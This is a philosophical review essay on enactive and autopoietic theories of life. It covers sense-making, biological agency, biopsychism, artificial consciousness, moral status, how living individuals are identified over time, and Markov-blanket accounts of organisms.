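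Some of the dynamical models offer a partial answer. Agmon and colleagues' measure, expected lifespan, can rank even states that are safe for the moment, because some leave a protocell better able to withstand the next disturbance. A standard based on survival can therefore be used to identify better states as well as ones to avoid. Barandiaran and Egbert's normative field does not help much, because it grades only the states from which a cell needs rescuing.

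It is harder to explain why people value things that do nothing to prolong their lives. Di Paolo and others have proposed that one organism can contain several self-maintaining identities, each with its own norms, and Barrett agrees that this enriches the theory considerably. A violinist's way of playing could then succeed or fail by a standard unrelated to the violinist's survival. But that standard is still whether the way of playing persists. If the violinist plays a piece the same way for twenty years, the habit counts as a success, even if the violinist has come to find the performance dull.

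### Meaning without content

Sense-making is supposed to give things meaning for an organism, but the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin doubt that this meaning involves any content. As Thompson explains in a 2018 review of their book *Evolving Enactivism*, they hold that a mental state has content only if it takes things to be a certain way, so that it could be inaccurate.

Hutto and Myin use the example of a frog that snaps at a fly. We might say that the part of its brain that evolved for snapping at flies represents a fly, but we could equally say that it represents a small, dark, moving thing. Natural selection favoured frogs that caught more flies under either description, so the evolved function does not determine the content of the representation. Hutto and Myin conclude that the frog targets the fly without representing it as anything. They think content appears only with public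 symbols and the practice of making claims, which would leave bacteria, frogs and much of human activity without it.

Thompson agrees that the frog has no inner symbol that stands for the fly, but denies that content requires one. An animal's body and skills affect how it encounters an object and what relevance the object has for it, and Thompson counts this way of encountering the object as a kind of content. This content depends on the relation between animal and object, and it is subject to norms even though it is not true or false. Thompson also complains that Hutto and Myin do not explain how people could have created public symbols if nobody's mind had content beforehand.

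Much of this dispute is about the word "content", since both sides accept that the frog is directed at the fly and both reject inner representations. The substantive disagreement is over whether the fly appears to the frog in some way. Hutto and Myin can agree that it does if "appears" means only that some features of the fly affect the frog and others don't. But if it means that the frog experiences the fly, Thompson needs a separate argument that frogs feel, and another that bacteria do.

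### Is agency a useful idea in biology?

Biologists have also been arguing about goals, using the term "agency" for the capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) write in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* that "there is no life without agency." In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) call agency a concept without a research program. They argue against the view that all organisms have agency and that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain it.

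DiFrisco and Gawne argue that behaviour alone does not reveal a goal. Animals reliably reach death, so a goal cannot simply be whatever state a system reliably reaches from many starting points. They therefore prefer to treat the goals of simple organisms as adaptations, outcomes that natural selection favoured in their ancestors. They also see no need to call it a decision when *E. coli* switches to digesting milk sugar. The bacterium has two stable states and moves between them as conditions change, and some nonliving chemical mixtures do much the same.

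*Antechinus*, a group of small marsupials, illustrates the difference between survival and reproduction. The males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia, liver damage and internal bleeding, and they die soon after the breeding season. Males live longer when experimenters keep them from mating. Whether the behaviour is adaptive depends on how many offspring it produces, not on what it does to the male.

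DiFrisco and Gawne think theories that define agency by a cell's self-maintenance explain the cell perfectly well and could drop the word "agency", and these theories are not their main target. But *Antechinus* is still a problem for Weber and Varela, because the male's most vigorous activity, mating, destroys the individual whose maintenance is supposed to be its basic purpose. Weber and Varela could point out that they did not mean mere survival, and that mating is part of the identity a male maintains. But then we could no longer work out the purpose from self-production, and would have to look at how the animal lives and probably at how it evolved.

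The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He argues that agency is something for biologists to explain, not an explanation that competes with mechanisms or natural selection. Photosynthesis consists of molecular events, but nobody proposes to drop the term. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but it does not predict when a particular hare will turn or when a hungry fox will decide the chase is not worth the effort. Ball concedes that some advocates of agency have made the bolder claims that DiFrisco and Gawne criticise.

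Ball and his opponents therefore agree that goal-directed behaviour evolved and that mechanisms produce it. They disagree about whether a general theory of agency would lead to any discoveries. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, see some practical advantages in explanations that refer to goals. Such explanations can be shorter, require less computation and suggest how something might work, though they may leave things out.

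In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) try to make agency testable. They define goal-directedness as self-maintenance that favours viability, and reserve "agency" for organisms that also anticipate possible futures and adjust how they interact with their environment accordingly. They propose provisional signs for recognising each in experiments. This answers the charge of emptiness better than Ball's comparison with photosynthesis does, because experiments could show that the distinction doesn't predict anything.

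Others separate goals from life. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, look for goal-directedness in any active system, whatever its material or origin. If they are right, finding a goal in a cell is no evidence that the cell's self-production gave rise to it, still less that the cell feels anything.

### Does everything alive feel?

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) avoids the word "sentience" because some researchers use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad. *Feeling vs. Moving* uses it for the ability to feel anything at all, even something neutral. Thompson uses it for the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, as does the rest of this section.

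In 1892 the biologist Ernst Haeckel coined the term "biopsychism" for the view that feeling is a vital activity of all organisms. In *Biopsychism, Minimal Life, and Sentience* (2018), Thompson restates it as the thesis that all and only living systems are sentient. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), Thompson asks whether the enactive view of life implies this thesis. On the enactive view, organisms create values by living and act on those values. If a bacterium avoids a poison because the poison is bad for it, one might think it must in some way feel the badness.

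Thompson considers this plausible but finds a gap in it. An organism can respond differently to good and bad things without their feeling good or bad to it. After a severe spinal injury, for example, a person may pull a foot away from a pinprick without feeling it. This shows that a protective response is not enough for pain, though not that a whole organism could live this way, since the spinal cord is only part of a person. Weber and Varela skip this gap in their sixth step, where they go from self-production to "sensation".

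Thompson also finds the case for zoopsychism inconclusive. Zoopsychism, the main alternative, holds that only animals are sentient. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka defend a narrower version. They attribute consciousness to most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, because these animals are capable of a complex form of learning. Such learning may be good evidence of consciousness, but its absence is evidence against consciousness only if consciousness requires that kind of learning, which biopsychists deny.

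### Consciousness in things that do not make themselves

Biopsychism holds that everything alive is sentient, including bacteria and plants, and that only living things are sentient, which rules out any machine that isn't alive. People who reject the first claim often take the second seriously.

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) connect consciousness with metabolism. They argue that a computer performs a particular computation only relative to choices people make, such as which voltages to count as the same state and where to draw the system's boundary. Consciousness can't depend on such choices, they argue, because a toothache hurts however anyone describes the brain. They conclude that consciousness must depend on physical processes that are organised in their own right, and they think metabolism grounds these processes. They leave open the possibility of artificial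 consciousness, provided it doesn't rest on computation alone. Other authors hold the stricter view that a conscious system must be part of something alive.

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort fourteen such challenges by the level at which they apply. They note that "enactivism" refers to a family of objections that appear at every level.

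| Level | What the enactive objection says consciousness needs |
|---|---|
| What the system does | A coupling with its surroundings that no program can compute |
| How the system does it | Continuous processing, which a digital machine can imitate but not carry out |
| What physically does it | Biological complexity, or being part of a living system |

They also grade the challenges by strength. The weakest kind is that consciousness depends on something besides computation, which does not rule out a conscious digital machine. A stronger kind is that such a machine would be very difficult to build, and the strongest is that it is impossible. The demand for self-production belongs at the physical level, but its strength depends on whether a digital machine could ever produce itself. Thompson's review allows that an artificial agent or robot may someday be autonomous and adaptive, as all organisms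 are.

Computational functionalists hold that the right computational organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. For them, metabolism matters in an animal because it keeps the brain working, and something else could do that job in a machine. They accept that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a program that simulates addition really does add, and they expect consciousness to be like addition. Critics object that what a system computes depends on an observer. David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini argue that it is determined by the causes at work in the system, including what the system would have done with different inputs. Bishop and Nasuto reply that these facts limit the possible descriptions but still leave the observer to choose between them.

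Even if Bishop and Nasuto's argument succeeds, it shows only that computation is not enough for consciousness. A separate argument would have to show that self-production is what is missing, because other theorists base consciousness on electromagnetic fields or on a system's causal structure, which are also physical and don't require metabolism. Functionalists, however, have not shown that consciousness is like addition, and the success of computational models in explaining behaviour does not establish it.

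### What would follow for moral status

A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. *Feeling vs. Moving* treats negative feelings as what matters for ethics. The philosopher Paul Taylor argued instead that every organism deserves respect because it has a good of its own, whether or not it feels anything. Sense-making resembles Taylor's idea, since it also implies that things can go well or badly for an organism.

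| What life brings by itself | If moral status requires feeling | If a good of one's own is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Every organism has moral status | Every organism has moral status |
| Sense-making without sentience | Only organisms that feel for some further reason have it | Every organism has it |
| Neither | Only organisms that feel for some further reason have it | Only organisms with a good of their own for some further reason have it |

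If all life were sentient, a course of antibiotics would harm billions of beings that count morally. Doctors could still be right to prescribe it, because a bacterium's feelings might be extremely faint and the patient's interests would count as well. If bacteria make sense of their world without feeling, the antibiotics harm them only in Taylor's sense. If being alive involves neither sense-making nor feeling, it does not settle an organism's moral status, and we have to look for other evidence, such as a complex nervous system or signs of pain.

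The table does not settle the status of machines, because some nonliving things might also have what all organisms have. Nobody has established that only living things can feel. If that were true, a nonliving computer would have no feelings to consider, however convincingly it described them. Campero and colleagues disagree among themselves about the objections they classify, but they conclude that digital consciousness deserves attention as long as those objections leave it any probability.

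## Arguments over what makes a living individual one and the same

Feelings and interests belong to particular individuals, so asking what a course of antibiotics harms requires knowing where one bacterium ends and how long it remains the same one. Maturana and Varela held that a living thing stays the same individual for as long as it conserves its organisation, even as its matter changes. Corris (2020), in *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems*, quotes a passage from the 1974 paper in which the cell persists "under permanent turnover of matter". The claim is attractive because matter is a poor guide to identity. Human red blood cells last about four months, but a person remains the same person as those cells are replaced.

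Montévil and Mossio (2020), in *The Identity of Organisms in Scientific Practice*, separate two questions that this claim conflates. The first is what belongs to an organism at a single moment and sets it apart from everything else. The second, about persistence, is whether an organism today is the same one that existed last year. Someone could know exactly which cells make up a caterpillar without knowing whether the butterfly will be the same animal.

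### Two cells with one organisation

Suppose two bacteria in a dish have the same genes and the same enzymes in the same amounts. They share an organisation and very nearly a structure, but they are two individuals. If one dies, it does not survive through the other, even though its kind of organisation continues there. "It conserved its organisation" must therefore refer to one particular running network, and a description of how the components are related isn't enough to identify that network.

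Varela used "identity" to mean both what kind of thing something is and which individual it is. In 1997 he wrote that every class of things has an identity peculiar to it, and that living things owe theirs to their kind of organisation. We can use this to say what sort of thing a bacterium is, but not which bacterium it is.

The fixed-point model of Sarti and Citti shows the gap clearly. To describe how a spot reproduces, they plot the field φ against its gradient and leave out position. Two spots that are copies of each other then trace the same closed curve, wherever they are on the surface. The curve describes what the spots have in common, but counting them requires their positions.

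The two bacteria can also be distinguished by their histories. Alvarado and Unwin (2017), in *Condiciones de identidad para organismos*, propose that *x* and *y* are the same organism if and only if the self-preserving activity of *y* caused *x*. Neither bacterium in the dish maintained the other, so they are different organisms. Division is harder to handle, because when a bacterium splits, its activity causes both daughters. If that activity counts as self-preserving, each daughter is identical to the mother, and the daughters are therefore identical to each other, which is false. The principle needs a way to distinguish self-preservation from reproduction.

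### Counting through a life cycle

In *Diachronic Identity in Complex Life Cycles*, DiFrisco and Mossio argue that an organism persists only if it has organisational continuity, a continuous causal process that links one organisational regime to the next, however much the materials and functions change. This continuity is not sufficient, because it also links parents to offspring. They therefore add that identity has a boundary in time whenever the number of continuous organised systems changes, through splitting, fusion or both.

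| Event | Number of organised systems | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|
| A bacterium divides equally | One becomes two | The mother ends and two new individuals begin |
| An early embryo splits into identical twins | One becomes two | Each twin begins at the split, not at fertilisation |
| An egg and a sperm fuse | Two become one | Both end and a new individual begins |
| A caterpillar becomes a butterfly | One throughout | The butterfly is the same individual |

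Metamorphosis shows how far DiFrisco and Mossio's account departs from Maturana and Varela's. Inside the pupa, much of the caterpillar's body breaks down, and many of the adult's organs grow from small clusters of cells that the caterpillar carried. The particular relations that made it a caterpillar don't survive. Maturana and Varela can say that its organisation survives only if "organisation" means self-production in general, which the butterfly shares with every other living thing. DiFrisco and Mossio let the organisation change and require only an unbroken link between its stages. Their account is better because it explains why the butterfly is the same animal as one caterpillar and not another.

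Their rule has trouble with unequal splits. A cell of baker's yeast buds off twenty or thirty small daughters in its life, and each leaves a scar on the mother's wall. Biologists count the scars to find the cell's age, which assumes that the same cell survived every budding. If a change in number ends every identity, the mother's identity ended each time it budded. If the change marks only the beginning of the bud, biologists need another way to identify the mother, and they use its size and scarred wall. These are facts about structure, which are irrelevant under the original claim.

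Freezing raises a similar problem. Clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen, where their chemistry practically stops, and some have developed normally after more than twenty years. According to the 1974 paper, a cell whose processes all stopped would be a crystal and no longer autopoietic. So either the thawed embryo is a new individual or an individual can survive a gap in its self-production. The second seems right, although the observer partly chooses how long a gap to allow, as with the glider. An arrangement of molecules lasts through the gap, and production can restart from it.

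In many-celled organisms, the answer also depends on whether one is counting cells or whole bodies. *Making Sense of Sense-Making* (Thompson and Stapleton, 2009) treats the single cell as the clearest case of an autonomous system and lists the bodies of many-celled animals among the other candidates. When a skin cell divides, its identity ends under DiFrisco and Mossio's rule, but the person's does not. Self-production can also continue unbroken in a person's cells after the person has died. Descendants of the tumour cells of Henrietta Lacks, who died of cancer in 1951, still grow in laboratories around the world.

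A body can also contain cells that began in somebody else. Di Paolo (2008), in *Extended Life*, mentions non-identical twins who exchange blood cells in the womb. The acquired cells can keep producing new ones for a lifetime, so some of one twin's blood descends from the other's fertilised egg. These cells are foreign by ancestry but belong to the body they are in, judging by what they do and what keeps them alive.

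### Pregnancy and resident microbes

Embryo and mother also exchange cells, but pregnancy raises a larger question about which processes belong to the same individual. Soon after a human embryo implants, it releases a hormone, hCG, that preserves a temporary gland in the mother's ovary, which would otherwise wither within about two weeks. The gland makes progesterone, which maintains the lining of the womb, and the lining supports the embryo. For several weeks, until the placenta takes over the supply of progesterone, these precarious processes form a closed loop that runs through two bodies.

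Di Paolo and Thompson's test for operational closure allows mother and embryo to count as one network, because the mother's heartbeat enables the embryo's growth and forms loops with her other organs. The stricter version, in which every process must lead back to every other, excludes her heart, which would keep beating without the embryo, but still groups one of her glands and the lining of her womb with the embryo. Neither version treats the embryo alone as the individual, as most people would.

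Whether mother and foetus are one system or two also affects persistence. If they are one, birth turns one individual into two. If they are two from an early stage, birth changes where the child is and how it gets oxygen, but not the number of individuals. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma has tentatively concluded that the foetus is part of the pregnant organism. Combined with DiFrisco and Mossio's rule, her view raises the same difficulty as budding yeast does, since it implies that giving birth ends the mother's existence, which nobody thinks is true.

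A tapeworm depends on its host, but the host can live well without it. Corris therefore treats the host as the parasite's environment, and points out that a system can need conditions that are not part of it. Mice kept in sterile cages can live without any gut bacteria, so the bacteria are not an enabling condition for a mouse's life there. Montévil and Mossio note that laboratory animals nevertheless tend to have different immune properties from wild ones, because they encounter fewer kinds of microbe. Microbes can therefore help determine what an animal is like without being part of it.

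Aphids are a closer case. They feed on plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids that they need. Bacteria called *Buchnera* live inside special cells in the aphid and make the missing amino acids, and they cannot live anywhere else. Antibiotics that kill the bacteria leave aphids stunted and almost sterile. Because the aphid and *Buchnera* depend on each other, there is a good argument for treating them as one larger individual. Yet each bacterium makes its own components and divides, which would make it an individual within an individual. Di Paolo expects identities to overlap and nest in this way, but it means that no one can say how many organisms there are without specifying a level.

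### Whether a living being can extend past its body

One organism's processes can run through another's body, or through water, soil or air, which has led to a dispute over what a membrane or skin contributes. On one reading of the original definition of autopoiesis, the boundary makes the system a distinct unit in space but doesn't settle which processes belong to it. Virgo (2016), in *Towards an enactive origin of life*, identifies the organism with a network of processes that includes chemical reactions and the transport of ions across membranes, but also growing a liver and learning to walk. A child learns to walk partly by holding on to furniture, so a network that includes this process is unlikely to stop at the skin.

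Di Paolo's main example is the water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater by trapping an air bubble with tiny hairs on its abdomen. As the insect uses up oxygen, more diffuses into the bubble from the water. Di Paolo suggests that the living system itself might be called extended, and proposes closure under precarious conditions as the test for what counts as part of it. The bubble seems to pass while the insect is submerged, because the insect needs it to breathe and its hairs hold it in place. On land the insect breathes without a bubble, so by this test it gains a part whenever it dives and loses that part when it leaves the water, which is odd but not contradictory.

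Villalobos and Razeto-Barry (2020), in *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?*, reply that this misreads the theory, although they concede that its original wording partly supports that reading. They define living beings as autopoietic bodies. Villalobos (2019), in *Living beings as autopoietic bodies*, explains that a body is a system whose properties keep its components from drifting apart. This condition serves mainly to exclude autocatalytic networks. Villalobos argues that these networks of reactions satisfy the old definition as worded even when their molecules diffuse freely, but biologists do not call them alive.

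Villalobos also insists that production means chemical reactions. An insulin pump linked to a smartphone extends the control of a person's blood sugar beyond the body, but the phone makes none of the person's components. The same reasoning applies to an imaginary brain in a vat that steers a distant body by radio. The brain's metabolism depends on the vat, so Villalobos counts brain and vat as one living being and the remote body as another, however well the two coordinate.

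A wood-rotting fungus poses a harder problem for this view. It releases enzymes that break wood down into sugars outside its threads, then uses those sugars to build more of itself, including more enzymes. Here a loop of chemical production does leave the body. Villalobos treats secretions as products that no longer belong to the organism. But these enzymes still contribute to the fungus's self-production after they leave, so the only reason to exclude them is their location.

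Stapleton (2019), in *Putting Autopoietic Bodies Under Pressure*, questions the idea of a body. Villalobos and Razeto-Barry had regarded Gaia, the Earth seen as a single living system, as an autopoietic system at most, and not as a body. But a human body holds together only within a certain range of surrounding pressures. Stapleton asks why gravity can't be part of the background for Gaia if pressure can be part of the background for a human body.

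Villalobos answers that a body must have a property that is necessary to hold it together under its actual conditions, but that property need not be sufficient under all conditions. The human body then still counts as a body, but Gaia becomes harder to exclude. Villalobos accepts that a star is a body because gravity holds it together, and the Earth's gravity likewise comes from its own mass. By that standard the Earth is a body too, and one could deny that it is a living being only by denying that it produces itself.

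Other commentators disagree about the proposal. Clavel Vázquez, in *Two challenges to the embodied version of the autopoietic theory*, argues that it fails to distinguish living beings that extend into their environment from those merely embedded in it. *Entrenchment implies that physiological and developmental processes are not organism-bound* sides with Villalobos and Razeto-Barry, arguing that processes can run beyond an organism and still centre on it. Kliska and Nehaniv (2024), in *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality*, ask whether self-production strictly needs a spatial boundary.

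The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *The necessity of extended autopoiesis*, Virgo (2019) still holds that the organism is the network, but concludes that the body keeps it distinct from its surroundings and from other organisms, as a particular individual. Villalobos could accept most of this. A biologist has to trace oxygen into the bubble to explain how a water boatman stays alive, but counts water boatmen by their bodies, so two insects that shared a bubble would still be two individuals.

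### Markov blankets

Bodies are hard to define physically, and a rival account defines the boundary statistically. It comes from the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which describes anything that lasts as a system that tends to stay in the states typical of it. A Markov blanket separates the system from everything else. It is a set of variables that screens off the inside from the outside, so that someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other:

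*p*(inside, outside | blanket) = *p*(inside | blanket) × *p*(outside | blanket)

Suppose sugar is present around a cell half the time. A receptor on the cell's surface is occupied 90% of the time when sugar is present and 10% of the time when it is absent. An enzyme inside is active 80% of the time when the receptor is occupied and 20% of the time when it is empty. Finding the enzyme active raises the probability of sugar outside from 50% to 74%, so the inside carries information about the outside. But if the receptor is occupied, the probability of sugar is 90% whether or not the enzyme is active, so the receptor is the blanket between the inside and the outside.

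*Multiscale integration* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2019) divides a blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In its example of a cell, the membrane's surface supplies the sensory states, and protein filaments that move the cell supply the active ones.

The principle then explains persistence in terms of surprise, which here means improbability. The surprise of a state with probability *p* is −ln *p*, so a state that occurs half the time has a surprise of 0.69 and one that occurs once in a thousand times has a surprise of 6.9. An organism that stays alive keeps to states that are unsurprising for its kind, as when a person's body temperature stays near 37 °C. Since an organism can't calculate surprise directly, according to the principle it instead reduces variational free energy, a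 quantity that is never smaller than the surprise.

The Markov blanket thus settles both questions about identity. It determines what belongs to the system now, and the system persists as long as it keeps its blanket and its typical states. Several supporters of the principle concluded that it reproduces the central insight of autopoiesis. But the principle does not yield one boundary for each organism. Ramstead and colleagues hold that cells, organs, whole animals, and animals together with their surroundings all have Markov blankets, and that the relevant one depends partly on what a researcher wants to explain.

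### Stable statistics and unstable organisms

In 2022 Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argued that the free energy principle and the enactive approach diverge. According to Guénin--Carlut's summary, they accept that the principle is useful in its own right, but see differences over history, agency and, above all, how living things constitute themselves. The sugar example shows why this last difference matters, since the probabilities would be the same whether the cell had made its receptor or an engineer had installed it. A Markov blanket describes statistical dependence between variables, whereas operational closure concerns which processes keep which others going.

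Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, objects that the principle reduces an organism to a kind of stability that pendulums also have. The control centre of Britain's electricity grid has a more complicated form of this stability. It forecasts demand and calls on reserves to hold the transmission lines at 400 kilovolts. The centre runs on electricity, so in a weak sense it depends on its own success. But if the power fails, its wires and transistors remain, and it can start again when the power returns. A cell's enzymes and membrane, by contrast, fall apart without the activity they make possible. Nave concludes that an organism's existence depends on its activity, which a theory of stable states leaves out.

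This difference is real, but Nave overstates it by saying that organisms disintegrate irretrievably without their activity. A frozen embryo has almost no activity and does not disintegrate, because the cold stops decay as well as repair. The difference holds for a cell at the temperature where it normally lives.

Turnover of matter causes a further difficulty. Calculating probabilities requires a fixed list of variables. If the variables describe particular molecules, the blanket soon consists of molecules that have left the membrane. A defender can make the variables describe roles instead, such as the state of whichever receptor is at a given place on the surface. That works only if the modeller can already recognise the same membrane as its molecules come and go, but the blanket was supposed to explain what makes it the same.

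Ramstead and colleagues conceded that the free energy principle does not by itself explain the processes that constitute living systems. They presented it as a constraint on other explanations, possibly including one based on closure. This position is sensible, but by taking it they gave up the claim that the principle can replace autopoiesis as an account of the living individual.

Guénin--Carlut's reply of October 2026 is more ambitious. It uses Friston's classical version of the principle only to describe what an organism does while the variables that matter to it stay the same. A relational version, drawn from work by Chris Fields, Friston and others, describes how those variables come to matter, a process Guénin--Carlut calls contextuality. For example, when a bacterium acquires a transport protein for a new sugar, its regulation can start to depend on the amount of that sugar, although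 the sugar was in the water all along. Both versions are supposed to apply to one physical system of constraints that the organism keeps rebuilding.

On this reply, the classical version covers an organism only between reorganisations, so much of the criticism still stands. Identity also still depends on the constraints. Even if the relational version correctly describes how one set of variables replaces another, both sets belong to the same bacterium only because its later constraints developed from its earlier ones. This is DiFrisco and Mossio's organisational continuity, which does not need a Markov blanket.

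### Organisms that change what they can do

A bacterium can also pick up a small ring of DNA with a gene for an enzyme that destroys penicillin. A dose that would have killed it an hour earlier is now harmless, so its viability region has changed along with its chemistry. The bacterium took up the DNA through its own activity. A description of its organisation that specified every enzyme would now be out of date, and one general enough to fit the cell both before and after the change would probably fit its neighbours too.

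Sarti and Citti's model allows such changes because its equations can vary as the cell passes from one closure to the next. Older equations stay in the cell's repertoire and can take effect again. If the equations stay constant, reproduction traces a closed loop in the model's diagram and each daughter is an exact copy, but if they change, the loop opens into a spiral. In the model, closure at each moment is therefore compatible with a changing organisation. But no single fixed point lasts from beginning to end, and the cell counts as the same one because its states are connected.

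Montévil and Mossio reach a similar position from laboratory practice. Biologists treat mice of the "black 6" strain as interchangeable because they share recent ancestors. Ancestry alone sets no limit on change, which is why snakes still count as tetrapods, the group descended from a four-limbed ancestor. A list of relations among an organism's parts does set limits, but it covers only the features someone thought to include. Montévil and Mossio therefore combine ancestry with such a list. They add that sameness fades over generations, so an experimental result may not hold for the strain's distant descendants.

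They are writing about classes of organisms, but a similar combination of history and closure suits a single organism. Its history determines which organism it is, and closure shows whether it is still alive. On this view, a woman of seventy is the same organism as a certain newborn because an unbroken process connects them, even if no detailed description of her organisation has been true throughout her life. This account leaves open how much an organism could change, without splitting or fusing, before it became a different one.
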